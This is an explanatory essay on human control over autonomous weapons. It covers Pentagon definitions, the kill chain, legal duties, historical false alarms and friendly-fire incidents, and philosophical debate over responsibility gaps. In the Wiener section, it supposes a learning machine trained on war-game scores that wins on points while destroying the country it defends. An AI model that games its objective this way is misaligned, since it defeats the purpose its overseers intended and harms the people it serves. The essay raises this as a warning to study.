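# Human control over autonomous weapons: the arguments and proposals for limiting autonomy

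## What autonomy in a weapon means and where people can keep control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Navies have relied on such guns against incoming missiles for decades. Cheap drones and image-recognition software are now making autonomous weapons available to many more armies, for use against vehicles and people as well as missiles. States have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the United States Congress, reports that about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations want a pre-emptive ban. The United States government does not support one.

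The dispute is over which parts of an attack people must keep for themselves. Hardly anyone wants to remove all automation from weapons, and few campaigners object to a heat-seeking missile that steers itself. States have not agreed on a definition of autonomy, and the negotiators' draft in Geneva has its own. The definition above follows Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again, with a review every year after that.

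### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. For targets that turn up at short notice, the U.S. Department of Defense (2018) lists six steps: find something, fix it (identify it and pin down where it is), track it, target it (select it for attack), engage it (attack it), and assess what happened after the strike.

Both armies in Ukraine carry out drone strikes daily. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind one small drone that hits a single target. The team has a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander. In one such strike, a reconnaissance drone might send back video of a tree line. The sensor operator notices a shape (find), recognises an armoured vehicle and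 marks its position (identify), and follows it as it moves (track). The commander orders a strike on it (select). The pilot flies the attack drone into the vehicle (engage), and the reconnaissance drone's video shows whether it burns or drives away (assess).

Software can do each of these jobs to some standard. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. They are used because a piloted drone depends on a radio link, and when jamming or a hill cuts the link, the drone usually falls or drifts off course. So engineers first automated the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks the vehicle and the drone finishes the dive alone, which leaves the choice of target largely with the pilot.

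Automating the earlier steps changes more. If software finds, identifies and tracks targets, the commander still chooses one, but from a list that the software drew up. Software that proposes targets to a person in this way is called a decision-support system. If software also selects the target, a person has chosen to launch the weapon but not which vehicle to attack.

Whether any army has handed the whole chain to a machine depends on the definition of autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence describes a Russian drone, the V2U, as autonomous. Noah Tan writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* (Just Security, July 2026) that it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande write that Russia has come closest with the V2U but that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine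 that takes a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack. Later in the same paper, they describe Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The Pentagon's standard is much lower, since a weapon only has to select and engage targets, and it can do both crudely.

### The loop and the Pentagon's three categories

Most public discussion describes human control in terms of a loop. A person is *in* the loop when each attack needs their approval, *on* the loop when they can watch the weapon and stop it, and *out* of the loop when they have neither role.

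The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but is designed to let an operator step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It still counts as autonomous because it attacks unless someone stops it. On a strict reading, a weapon that no operator could stop in time would not qualify as operator-supervised.

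The semi-autonomous category is broad. Such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. Only the selection must remain with the operator. One selection can cover a whole group, so an operator considered "in the loop" may destroy six vehicles with a single approval.

The categories depend on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service points out. They also depend on what operators intend and how they use the weapon. For example, a homing missile that looks for its target only after launch will lock on to any suitable object in its seeker's field of view. The Pentagon still counts it as semi-autonomous if crews fire it so that, very probably, only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. If a crew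 fired the same missile into a crowded strait on the chance of meeting an enemy ship, the missile would be selecting its own target.

Anduril's Altius drones, a newer case, can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a group. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target. Just Security describes this as a potentially autonomous weapon that reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in his commentary on the revision that the Aegis system on American warships and the Patriot air-defence system have several modes with different degrees of autonomy (Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*).

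If a weapon's category depends on how people use it, an outsider cannot check the category by inspecting the weapon, and a commander under pressure can change it with a setting. The Pentagon's approval rules partly answer this objection, since a weapon with an autonomous mode does not pass as semi-autonomous merely because crews seldom switch that mode on. A better answer is that a definition cannot leave out use. Scharre observes that how people use a weapon can affect its safety and even its lawfulness, and this is as true of artillery as of drones. A test of capability alone would treat a missile-defence gun in the open ocean the same as that gun pointed at a harbour full of ferries.

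Bondar and Mande object instead that the Pentagon still pictures the weapon as the thing that flies. If a command system fuses the sensor feeds, assigns targets and sends drones to hit them, they would count that software as an autonomous weapon in its own right, because it does the selecting. This follows naturally from a definition based on function. But their wording covers any software agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a good deal of intelligence and logistics software. The narrower part of their proposal is stronger, because software that picks targets and orders strikes without anyone's approval does select and engage targets, whatever hardware carries the explosive.

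### Three things to limit

People in this debate tend to confuse three different limits on autonomy. The first restricts the tasks given to the machine, for instance by leaving target selection to a person. The second requires a person to supervise the attack and have a working means to stop it. The third sets bounds beforehand on what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long.

The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, flies over an area, waits for an enemy radar to switch on, and dives into it. It finds, selects and attacks the target without anyone having to approve the individual strike, so under the Pentagon's definition it was arguably an autonomous weapon thirty years before the present alarm. Control over it comes almost entirely from limits on what it can attack, when and where. Its target profile, meaning the set of sensor readings that triggers an attack, is restricted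 to a radar signal. Its fuel limits how long it can search, and its flight plan limits where. These limits are more effective in a desert or at sea than in a town, because a radar signal doesn't show whether there is a clinic next door.

Ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx combine the limits differently. In automatic mode, the gun detects an incoming missile by radar, tracks it and fires, because a missile skimming the waves leaves only seconds to react. There is no task limit here either. But the crew is aboard, has good reason to watch the gun and can switch it off. The gun also fires at fast objects close to the ship and stops when the threat ends. Critics of autonomous weapons mostly don't object to such guns.

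A proposal for "human control" is unclear unless it specifies which limit it means. A rule that a person must approve every target would forbid both the gun and the Harpy in their normal mode. A rule requiring supervision would permit the gun but forbid the Harpy. A rule on bounds could permit both, depending on how tight the bounds are. The 2023 directive contains a rule of this last kind, which requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, or else break off or ask for new instructions. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That is correct, but the rule sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, and a commander may intend a very large area.

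### The formation that scatters

Just Security describes a case that makes all of this harder to apply. A reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up and taken cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

The 2023 directive defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A particular model of tank does not count. A weapon launched at a formation that a person selected is therefore clearly semi-autonomous at launch. Scharre calls the definition the most significant clarification in the revised text because it settles how much a weapon may do and still be semi-autonomous. However, the definition does not cover what happens if the tanks stop being a discrete group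 after launch.

If the answer is no, the drones must turn back or get a new selection from the operator. The human choice then covers only the situation the commander saw, with these tanks together in this field. This limit has military disadvantages. Jamming may have cut the link, in which case nobody can make a new selection, and any formation that scatters in time escapes.

Suppose instead that the drones may attack any tank they find in the area. In twenty minutes, a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres, so the original formation could be anywhere in a circle of over 300 square kilometres, even before counting the swarm's flight time. Other tanks may be inside that circle, including friendly ones of the same model, since both armies in Ukraine inherited Soviet designs. The software cannot tell which tanks belonged to the original formation unless something has tracked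 them throughout. In practice the order has become "attack tanks in this area", which describes a class of target and makes the swarm an autonomous weapon. People still set the bounds of the attack, but they no longer choose the individual targets.

A defender of the swarm can point out that a homing missile's seeker also picks from whatever is in view, and that the Pentagon accepts a high probability that only the chosen target is there. The swarm's search area is a larger field of view, but that probability falls as the area grows and the minutes pass. No sharp line separates the two cases, which is presumably why the directive gives examples.

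A third possibility is that a drone overhead kept every tank in sight from the moment of selection. The swarm would then be attacking exactly the vehicles that a person chose, and the semi-autonomous label seems fair. But one tank may now stand in a barnyard with a family in the house. The commander chose the targets and also judged that hitting them where they stood was acceptable, and even perfect tracking doesn't extend that judgment to a new location. It is unclear whether or how the law could hold the commander responsible if the strike goes wrong, and Just Security leaves that question open.

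### Four legal duties

The law applies to the second job, judging the circumstances. The fullest statement of the rules is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core duties as binding. Four of these duties matter for autonomous weapons.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. Soldiers who have surrendered, or whose wounds have put them out of the fight, are off limits too.
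- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not strike when they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. There is no exchange rate between the two, and the answer for the same tank differs between an open field and a barnyard.
- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one and choose means that spare civilians. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.
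- **Legal review.** A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether its use would break the law in some or all circumstances.

None of the four duties mentions software. CNN reported that, apart from making commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions, the law places no explicit limit on where in the kill chain an army may use AI. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether the duties still require a human to make certain choices. The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to apply to the Harpy or the swarm, because it assumes that a person or a machine is able to notice the family in the house.

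Lawyers review a weapon before it enters service. The review is harder when the weapon's category depends on its operating modes and the orders for its use, because lawyers have to examine those as well as the machine. The U.S. Department of Defense requires legal review of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and requires another review when a military service modifies one.

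## 1960 to 2003: Early warnings about machines too fast to correct, and the first accidents

People can fulfil the duty to call off an attack only if they notice in time that it is going wrong. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener gave reasons to doubt that they could, at a time when guided weapons were still crude. Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

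### Wiener's argument

Wiener thought that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but too late to change its course. Many people at the time believed that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, and concluded that people could always step in and correct it. Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers and adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the person who had written it. The programmer could presumably work out why a winning move had worked, but only after losing.

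A working off switch is not enough if the operator doesn't know what the machine is doing. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because the body sends no signal of its position.

Wiener expected machines to do what people specified, even when that differed from what they meant, which made the machines' speed matter more. He illustrated the difference with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

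He applied this to nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that armies would let learning machines control the launch of weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because people would not survive enough of them to train it. It would have to learn from war games, which have rules for who wins. If those rules awarded points for destroying enemy missile silos but deducted none for losing cities at home, the machine could win on points and destroy the country it was defending.

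Wiener's argument applies only when a machine both acts too fast to correct and has the wrong purpose. The Phalanx gun is tolerable despite its speed because its purpose is narrow and nearly always right, and people can usually switch off a slow machine that has the wrong purpose. Wiener's remedy is weak, since it amounts to using more imagination in advance. He also seems to assume that people with enough time and information will correct mistakes.

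### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Missile warning was an early test of that assumption because the machines only reported possible attacks, leaving people to decide how to respond. American satellites scanned for the heat of rocket motors, and radars for the missiles themselves. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado combined the readings and sent the results to other command posts. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, United States senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) put the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine could arrive much sooner. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* concerns a false report of a submarine missile launch off Oregon, which left the White House aide William Odom wondering how to use "the remaining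 four or five minutes".

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines alone. A simulated attack meant for testing had got into the live system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a collection of memos, includes the defence secretary's explanation to President Carter. Officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, and they judged the warning false in under six minutes. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, had taken off by then or soon after.

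The press blamed the failure on someone loading the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), the general commanding NORAD, told the Air Force after months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 had a clearer cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began turning some of the zeros into twos. At Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, the display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no screen showing what they were transmitting. When they ran the same equipment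 three days later to find the fault, the false missiles reappeared and the crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because only people could order a response and many more steps were required between starting an engine and dropping a bomb. That seems right, but it leaves out how long the alert lasted. According to declassified timelines, the 3 June alert ended about 33 minutes after the first false reading, longer than a land-based missile would have needed to arrive, even though the officers had known almost at once that the data were wrong.

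According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan concluded that the same error might have led nervous officers to launch the bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night or the two countries had been in a crisis. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers could mistake an American alert for preparations to attack, and a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. AI researchers later raised a similar fear about autonomous weapons on both sides of a border.

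### Petrov in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when the computer reported an American missile launch, and then four more. It rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that his instructions were to rely on the computer's readings and report them. Instead, he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded after twenty-three minutes, he knew the alert was false.

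The likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun were in line that night, which was close to the equinox. High clouds could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite with a glare like that of a rocket's exhaust. The Soviet Union had added these satellites to its warning system only that year, hoping to increase the leadership's warning time from 15 minutes to perhaps 30.

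Petrov had two reasons for doubt. Operators of a separate radar system told him they saw no missiles. If these were ground radars, this proved little at first, because they would detect warheads only about 15 minutes before impact. His better reason was his belief that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, which none of the computer's many checks took into account.

The popular claim that he saved the world is probably overstated. The alarm very likely went up the chain automatically, at least three levels of command above him would have assessed it, and Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on their own soil. Still, he rejected a warning that the system rated as highly reliable, and he was right. Later in the decade, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could launch a semi-automatic strike if it detected nuclear explosions and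 lost contact with the leadership, but a few officers in a deep bunker still controlled the final step.

### Strategic Computing and its critics

A month after Petrov's night shift, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA presented Congress with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to build intelligent machines for war. The plan raised the prospect of "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack, according to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*. The first projects were more modest: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help manage a carrier group's battles. Although Wiener had treated speed as a reason for caution, DARPA treated it as a reason to automate. Its director argued that existing computers adapted poorly to unexpected enemy actions, and that the growing pace of war made this worse.

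Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group dating from 1981 (Finn and DuPont, 2020, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*), thought the agency was promising something software could not deliver. Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman made the group's case in a 1984 assessment of the programme. They argued that engineers can test a program only in situations that someone has thought of. Engineers can sometimes also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but the specification describes the world as the people who wrote it imagined it. If something happens that they left out, the program can follow its instructions perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

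Critics often cited a false alarm from 1960, when an American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and the system reported a missile attack. The echoes were real, but the designers had not allowed for the moon. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, a 1980s essay named after the episode, disputed the idea that expert systems, programs built from the rules of human specialists, could make critical decisions quickly from masses of imprecise data. By then both alliances had missiles in Europe within eight minutes' flight of their targets. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the government's auditors at GAO, judged the test-data and chip failures preventable but conceded that radars could report false launches again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

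A supporter of the programme could rightly reply that people also often mishandle situations they did not foresee. The argument therefore cannot show that a person is always the safer choice, only that nobody can certify a machine for the unexpected. How much that matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, described a trade-off between the speed and precision of computers and the danger when critical ones fail. The 1984 assessment similarly objected to relying on such systems where an error would be devastating. That objection has much less force for a machine that hunts mines on the seabed.

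Strategic Computing ran until 1993, the year in which Roland's (2002) history of the programme, *Strategic Computing*, ends. The programme spent about a billion dollars and did not produce the thinking machines it had advertised, so its results never settled the dispute.

### Perrow's theory of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason to expect accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too fast for anyone to stop and think. He argued that if a system has both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident that no operator understands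 in time. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. For example, engineers added a message to check NORAD's communication lines and make the system more dependable, but in 1980 that message carried a false warning of an attack.

Perrow also saw that the people in charge of a complex, tightly coupled system face conflicting demands. They must leave operators free to improvise, because no manual covers every surprise, but also drill them to follow procedures immediately, because there is no time for anything else. Hart and Goldwater had raised this problem when they asked whether any checklist could cover every scenario, or whether training could balance checklists against judgment, but they left the question open.

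Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because an accident confirms it and a long run without accidents can always mean that the accident hasn't happened yet. A rival school of researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast, and credited their good records to training, redundancy and a habit of reporting errors. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 partly support both views. The network produced strange failures, as Perrow would expect, but independent sensors and a few minutes of slack stopped them from spreading. A missile battery defending itself has fewer independent sensors and less time.

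### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civil traffic. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the plane down, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which had the recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But one operator reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the inquiry, he had left his equipment set to the area of the airport, where it probably picked up a different aircraft. Others then mistook the airliner for an F-14, and in the last minutes men called out that it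 was descending towards the ship while the system's data showed it still climbing.

The crew had several ways to check. Their consoles could show the aircraft's altitude, although the large screen in front of the captain did not. Someone looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it; the plane had left 27 minutes late. The ship radioed warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, all during a gun battle.

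Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the combat system's data alone. The Navy was investigating itself, but the finding rests on recordings and does not flatter the crew. It counts against the view that a human decision is a safeguard in itself, because Rogers made the decision using good information that the people around him had corrupted before it reached him. The system's design was also partly to blame, since the main display left out the most telling number.

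### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have been heading for the battery's crew. The software's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. This is close to Wiener's imitation purpose, because the Army wanted protection from Iraqi missiles but its software was set to detect anything that flew like a missile.

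The crew had about a minute and could check very little. They interrogated the aircraft electronically and got no answer, probably because its identification equipment had failed. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had no good link to other units that might have known about the Tornado. Their training had covered generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The jet's flight path was changing, so the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited.

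On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without meaning to order an attack, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

A review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in this war Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at targets Patriot was defending, while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software misidentified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, there would be about four false detections alongside the nine real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and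 training to make this possible.

### Why Petrov could refuse

Petrov and the Patriot crews all faced a machine that reported an attack with confidence. Time cannot be the whole explanation for why they responded differently. Petrov had perhaps a quarter of an hour before his superiors would run short of options, while the crews had a minute, but Rogers had nearly four minutes and correct data within reach and still fired.

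The consequences of waiting also differed. If Petrov wrongly called the alarm false, the Soviet Union still had other warning centres and officers, and its forces could retaliate after the first explosions. The Patriot crew and Rogers expected to die if they wrongly held fire. Someone in that position tends to read doubtful evidence as a threat, whether it comes from a computer or a shipmate. Requiring a person to approve each attack does not change this, and armies have the strongest case for automatic fire in self-defence.

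Petrov also had an idea of how a nuclear war would begin, and he could check the computer's report against it. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had no comparable picture of the sky around them, because nobody had connected them to one. The Vincennes crew were misled by their picture of the situation, because they expected an attack from Bandar Abbas and took the airliner to be part of it. Later experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, tested some of these differences.

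One correct refusal is also weak evidence of how people would usually act. Petrov told the BBC that he had put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues would have passed the alarm on.

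## 2004 to 2013: The moral and legal case against machines that choose whom to kill

After the Vincennes and Patriot accidents, investigators could still look for the people who made the mistakes. A captain had given an order, and someone had accepted software criteria that were too broad. In the 2000s, philosophers began to ask who would be responsible for a death if a weapon chose the target itself. Others doubted that a machine could follow the law of war, or thought that no machine should decide to kill even if it could follow that law.

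### Who answers for the machine's choice

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name, though it mentions weapons only in passing. Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, but if the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say he never steered it there, and the programmer can say the algorithm was sound and the rover went wrong because of what it had learned on Mars.

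Engineers can read and correct the rules in an expert system. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so engineers can test its behaviour but cannot simply look up what it knows. If it also learns by trial and error while in use, it makes errors as part of learning and keeps changing after it has been tested. Matthias still thought that society could not do without such machines, and he wanted morality and law to find a way to deal with harm for which nobody could fairly be blamed.

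The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a harsher conclusion for war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine understood the situation and had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument runs:

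1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the people it kills.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough to choose its own targets, nobody can fairly answer for its choices.
3. It is therefore unethical to use such a weapon.

Sparrow based the first premise on respect. He argued that an attacker treats an enemy like vermin if nobody has to answer for that enemy's death. The premise also has a practical justification, because courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepted that wars produce some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objected to weapons that would typically have this result.

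He argued for the second premise by considering the programmer, the commander and the machine in turn. Negligent programmers are at fault, but careful ones may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target. If the weapon learns from experience, they also cannot predict what it will choose, and blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

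The commander is a more natural candidate for blame. An officer who fires artillery accepts responsibility for the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow allowed that existing autonomous weapons might be close enough to artillery for the same rule to apply. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more a weapon really does, the less fair it is to punish an officer who did not control the choice.

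That leaves the machine, but Sparrow argued that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering we would take seriously. A robot capable of such suffering would be a moral person, and armies would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place. He compared the robots armies might actually build to child soldiers, who make real decisions their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be blamed for them.

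Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow expected this to work only in the short to medium term, because enemies would jam the radio links and combat would become too fast for people. Even before then, approval might not fully solve the problem. If software marks an aircraft as hostile on a pilot's display and the pilot fires, the software has already made part of the decision.

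### Negligence, tolerable risk and command

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, used the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. They agreed that responsibility gaps exist. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys murdered the British toddler James Bulger, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But when the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving someone a weapon they are not competent to use is negligent, even if they are nearly competent.

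This argument covers the robot that bombs prisoners if its owners had reason to expect something of the kind, but not a well-tested weapon that fails in a way nobody foresaw. For that case, Simpson and Müller borrowed an idea from engineering. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, and the public decides how much safety is worth paying for. A driver who takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons is to blame if it collapses, but perhaps nobody is to blame if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years. Simpson and Müller called the required degree of reliability a tolerance level and argued that weapons could have one too. Regulators would set it, engineers would build to it, and officers would use the weapon only in the conditions it covered. Some civilians might still die without anyone being to blame, but in their view that alone would not make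 the weapon impermissible.

Matthias had rejected this kind of answer in a footnote about lifts. He thought that statistics on how well most lifts work couldn't rule out a particular error, and so didn't help decide who was responsible for one. Simpson and Müller can reply that people accept bridges and medicines on the basis of such statistics. However, people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas civilians near an enemy's robots never agreed to the risk.

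To meet this objection, Simpson and Müller compared ways of reducing a danger. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11 by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. Those million can fairly complain that others are safer at their expense. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and cuts it to 1 in a million for the rest. This leaves 10 expected deaths, and although some people gain more than others, nobody is worse off.

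Simpson and Müller thought robots could resemble the second policy. The attacker's soldiers would face no danger, and enemy civilians would be safer than if a human army were fighting. Their slogan was "Regulate; don't ban," and they set two conditions. The risk to enemy civilians had to be lower than with an all-human army and as low as the technology allowed. They expected some robots to meet both conditions, for example in combat between aircraft, under water, or against armoured vehicles with distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

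The comparison assumes that the war would happen anyway. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, questioned that assumption in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He pointed out that if the public would not support a ground invasion, the alternative to unmanned weapons may be no attack at all. In that case these weapons increase the risk to civilians, however precise they are. Simpson and Müller accepted this as a serious objection but treated it as separate from their own argument.

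Another reply to Sparrow, from military lawyers, is that commanders already answer for subordinates they do not fully control. Schulzke argued in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command could also settle who was responsible for a robot. But the existing legal doctrine, as Heyns explained, applies only to commanders who knew or should have known that a subordinate planned a crime and then failed to prevent or punish it. A robot doesn't plan crimes in the legal sense, and it is unclear how much an officer should know about its software. Victims could try to sue the manufacturer, but they would often have to do so in a foreign country and with little money.

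Heyns suggested that states could name a responsible person before each use, record what the weapon does and review every killing, or divide responsibility among the people involved. They could also amend the rules on command responsibility, or put more weight on the responsibility of the state. These measures could close much of the responsibility gap for present weapons. It is fair to blame an officer who knew a weapon's limits, accepted responsibility in advance and then used it outside those limits. Sparrow's objection still holds only for a weapon that could do things nobody could have warned the officer about, and an army that fields such a weapon has arguably been negligent already.

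A later article, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejected the idea of a gap and called the assumptions behind it incoherent. There does seem to be a tension in saying that a machine makes genuine decisions but can't be responsible for them. If it really decides, it is hard to see why it escapes blame, and if it only runs a program, the people who built and used it made the decision. Sparrow's best defence here is his example of children, who decide things without being fully responsible.

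### Whether machines can obey the law

*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, predicted that fully autonomous weapons would kill people unlawfully. It argued that the duties of distinction and proportionality often call for human judgment, which machines lack, so armies could not use such weapons lawfully. Its main example was a soldier who must distinguish a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. According to Human Rights Watch, the soldier has to understand the person's intentions, which a robot could not do.

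A robot could mistake a fighter in plain clothes for a civilian, or a civilian carrying a large piece of metal for a fighter. Heyns also doubted that robots could recognise someone who was badly wounded or surrendering. He drew on the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thought the available sensors were inadequate for telling fighters from civilians.

Better cameras would not be enough, because a person's legal category depends on what they are doing and why. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Red Cross's three tests for this, the act must be likely to do harm of a certain gravity, must cause that harm directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the American philosopher of technology Peter Asaro (2012) used these tests to show how much interpretation the law requires. A man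 digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain. A villager who shoots at soldiers in self-defence against an unlawful attack does not legally count as taking part in the fighting, but a sensor would still detect a person firing a rifle at troops.

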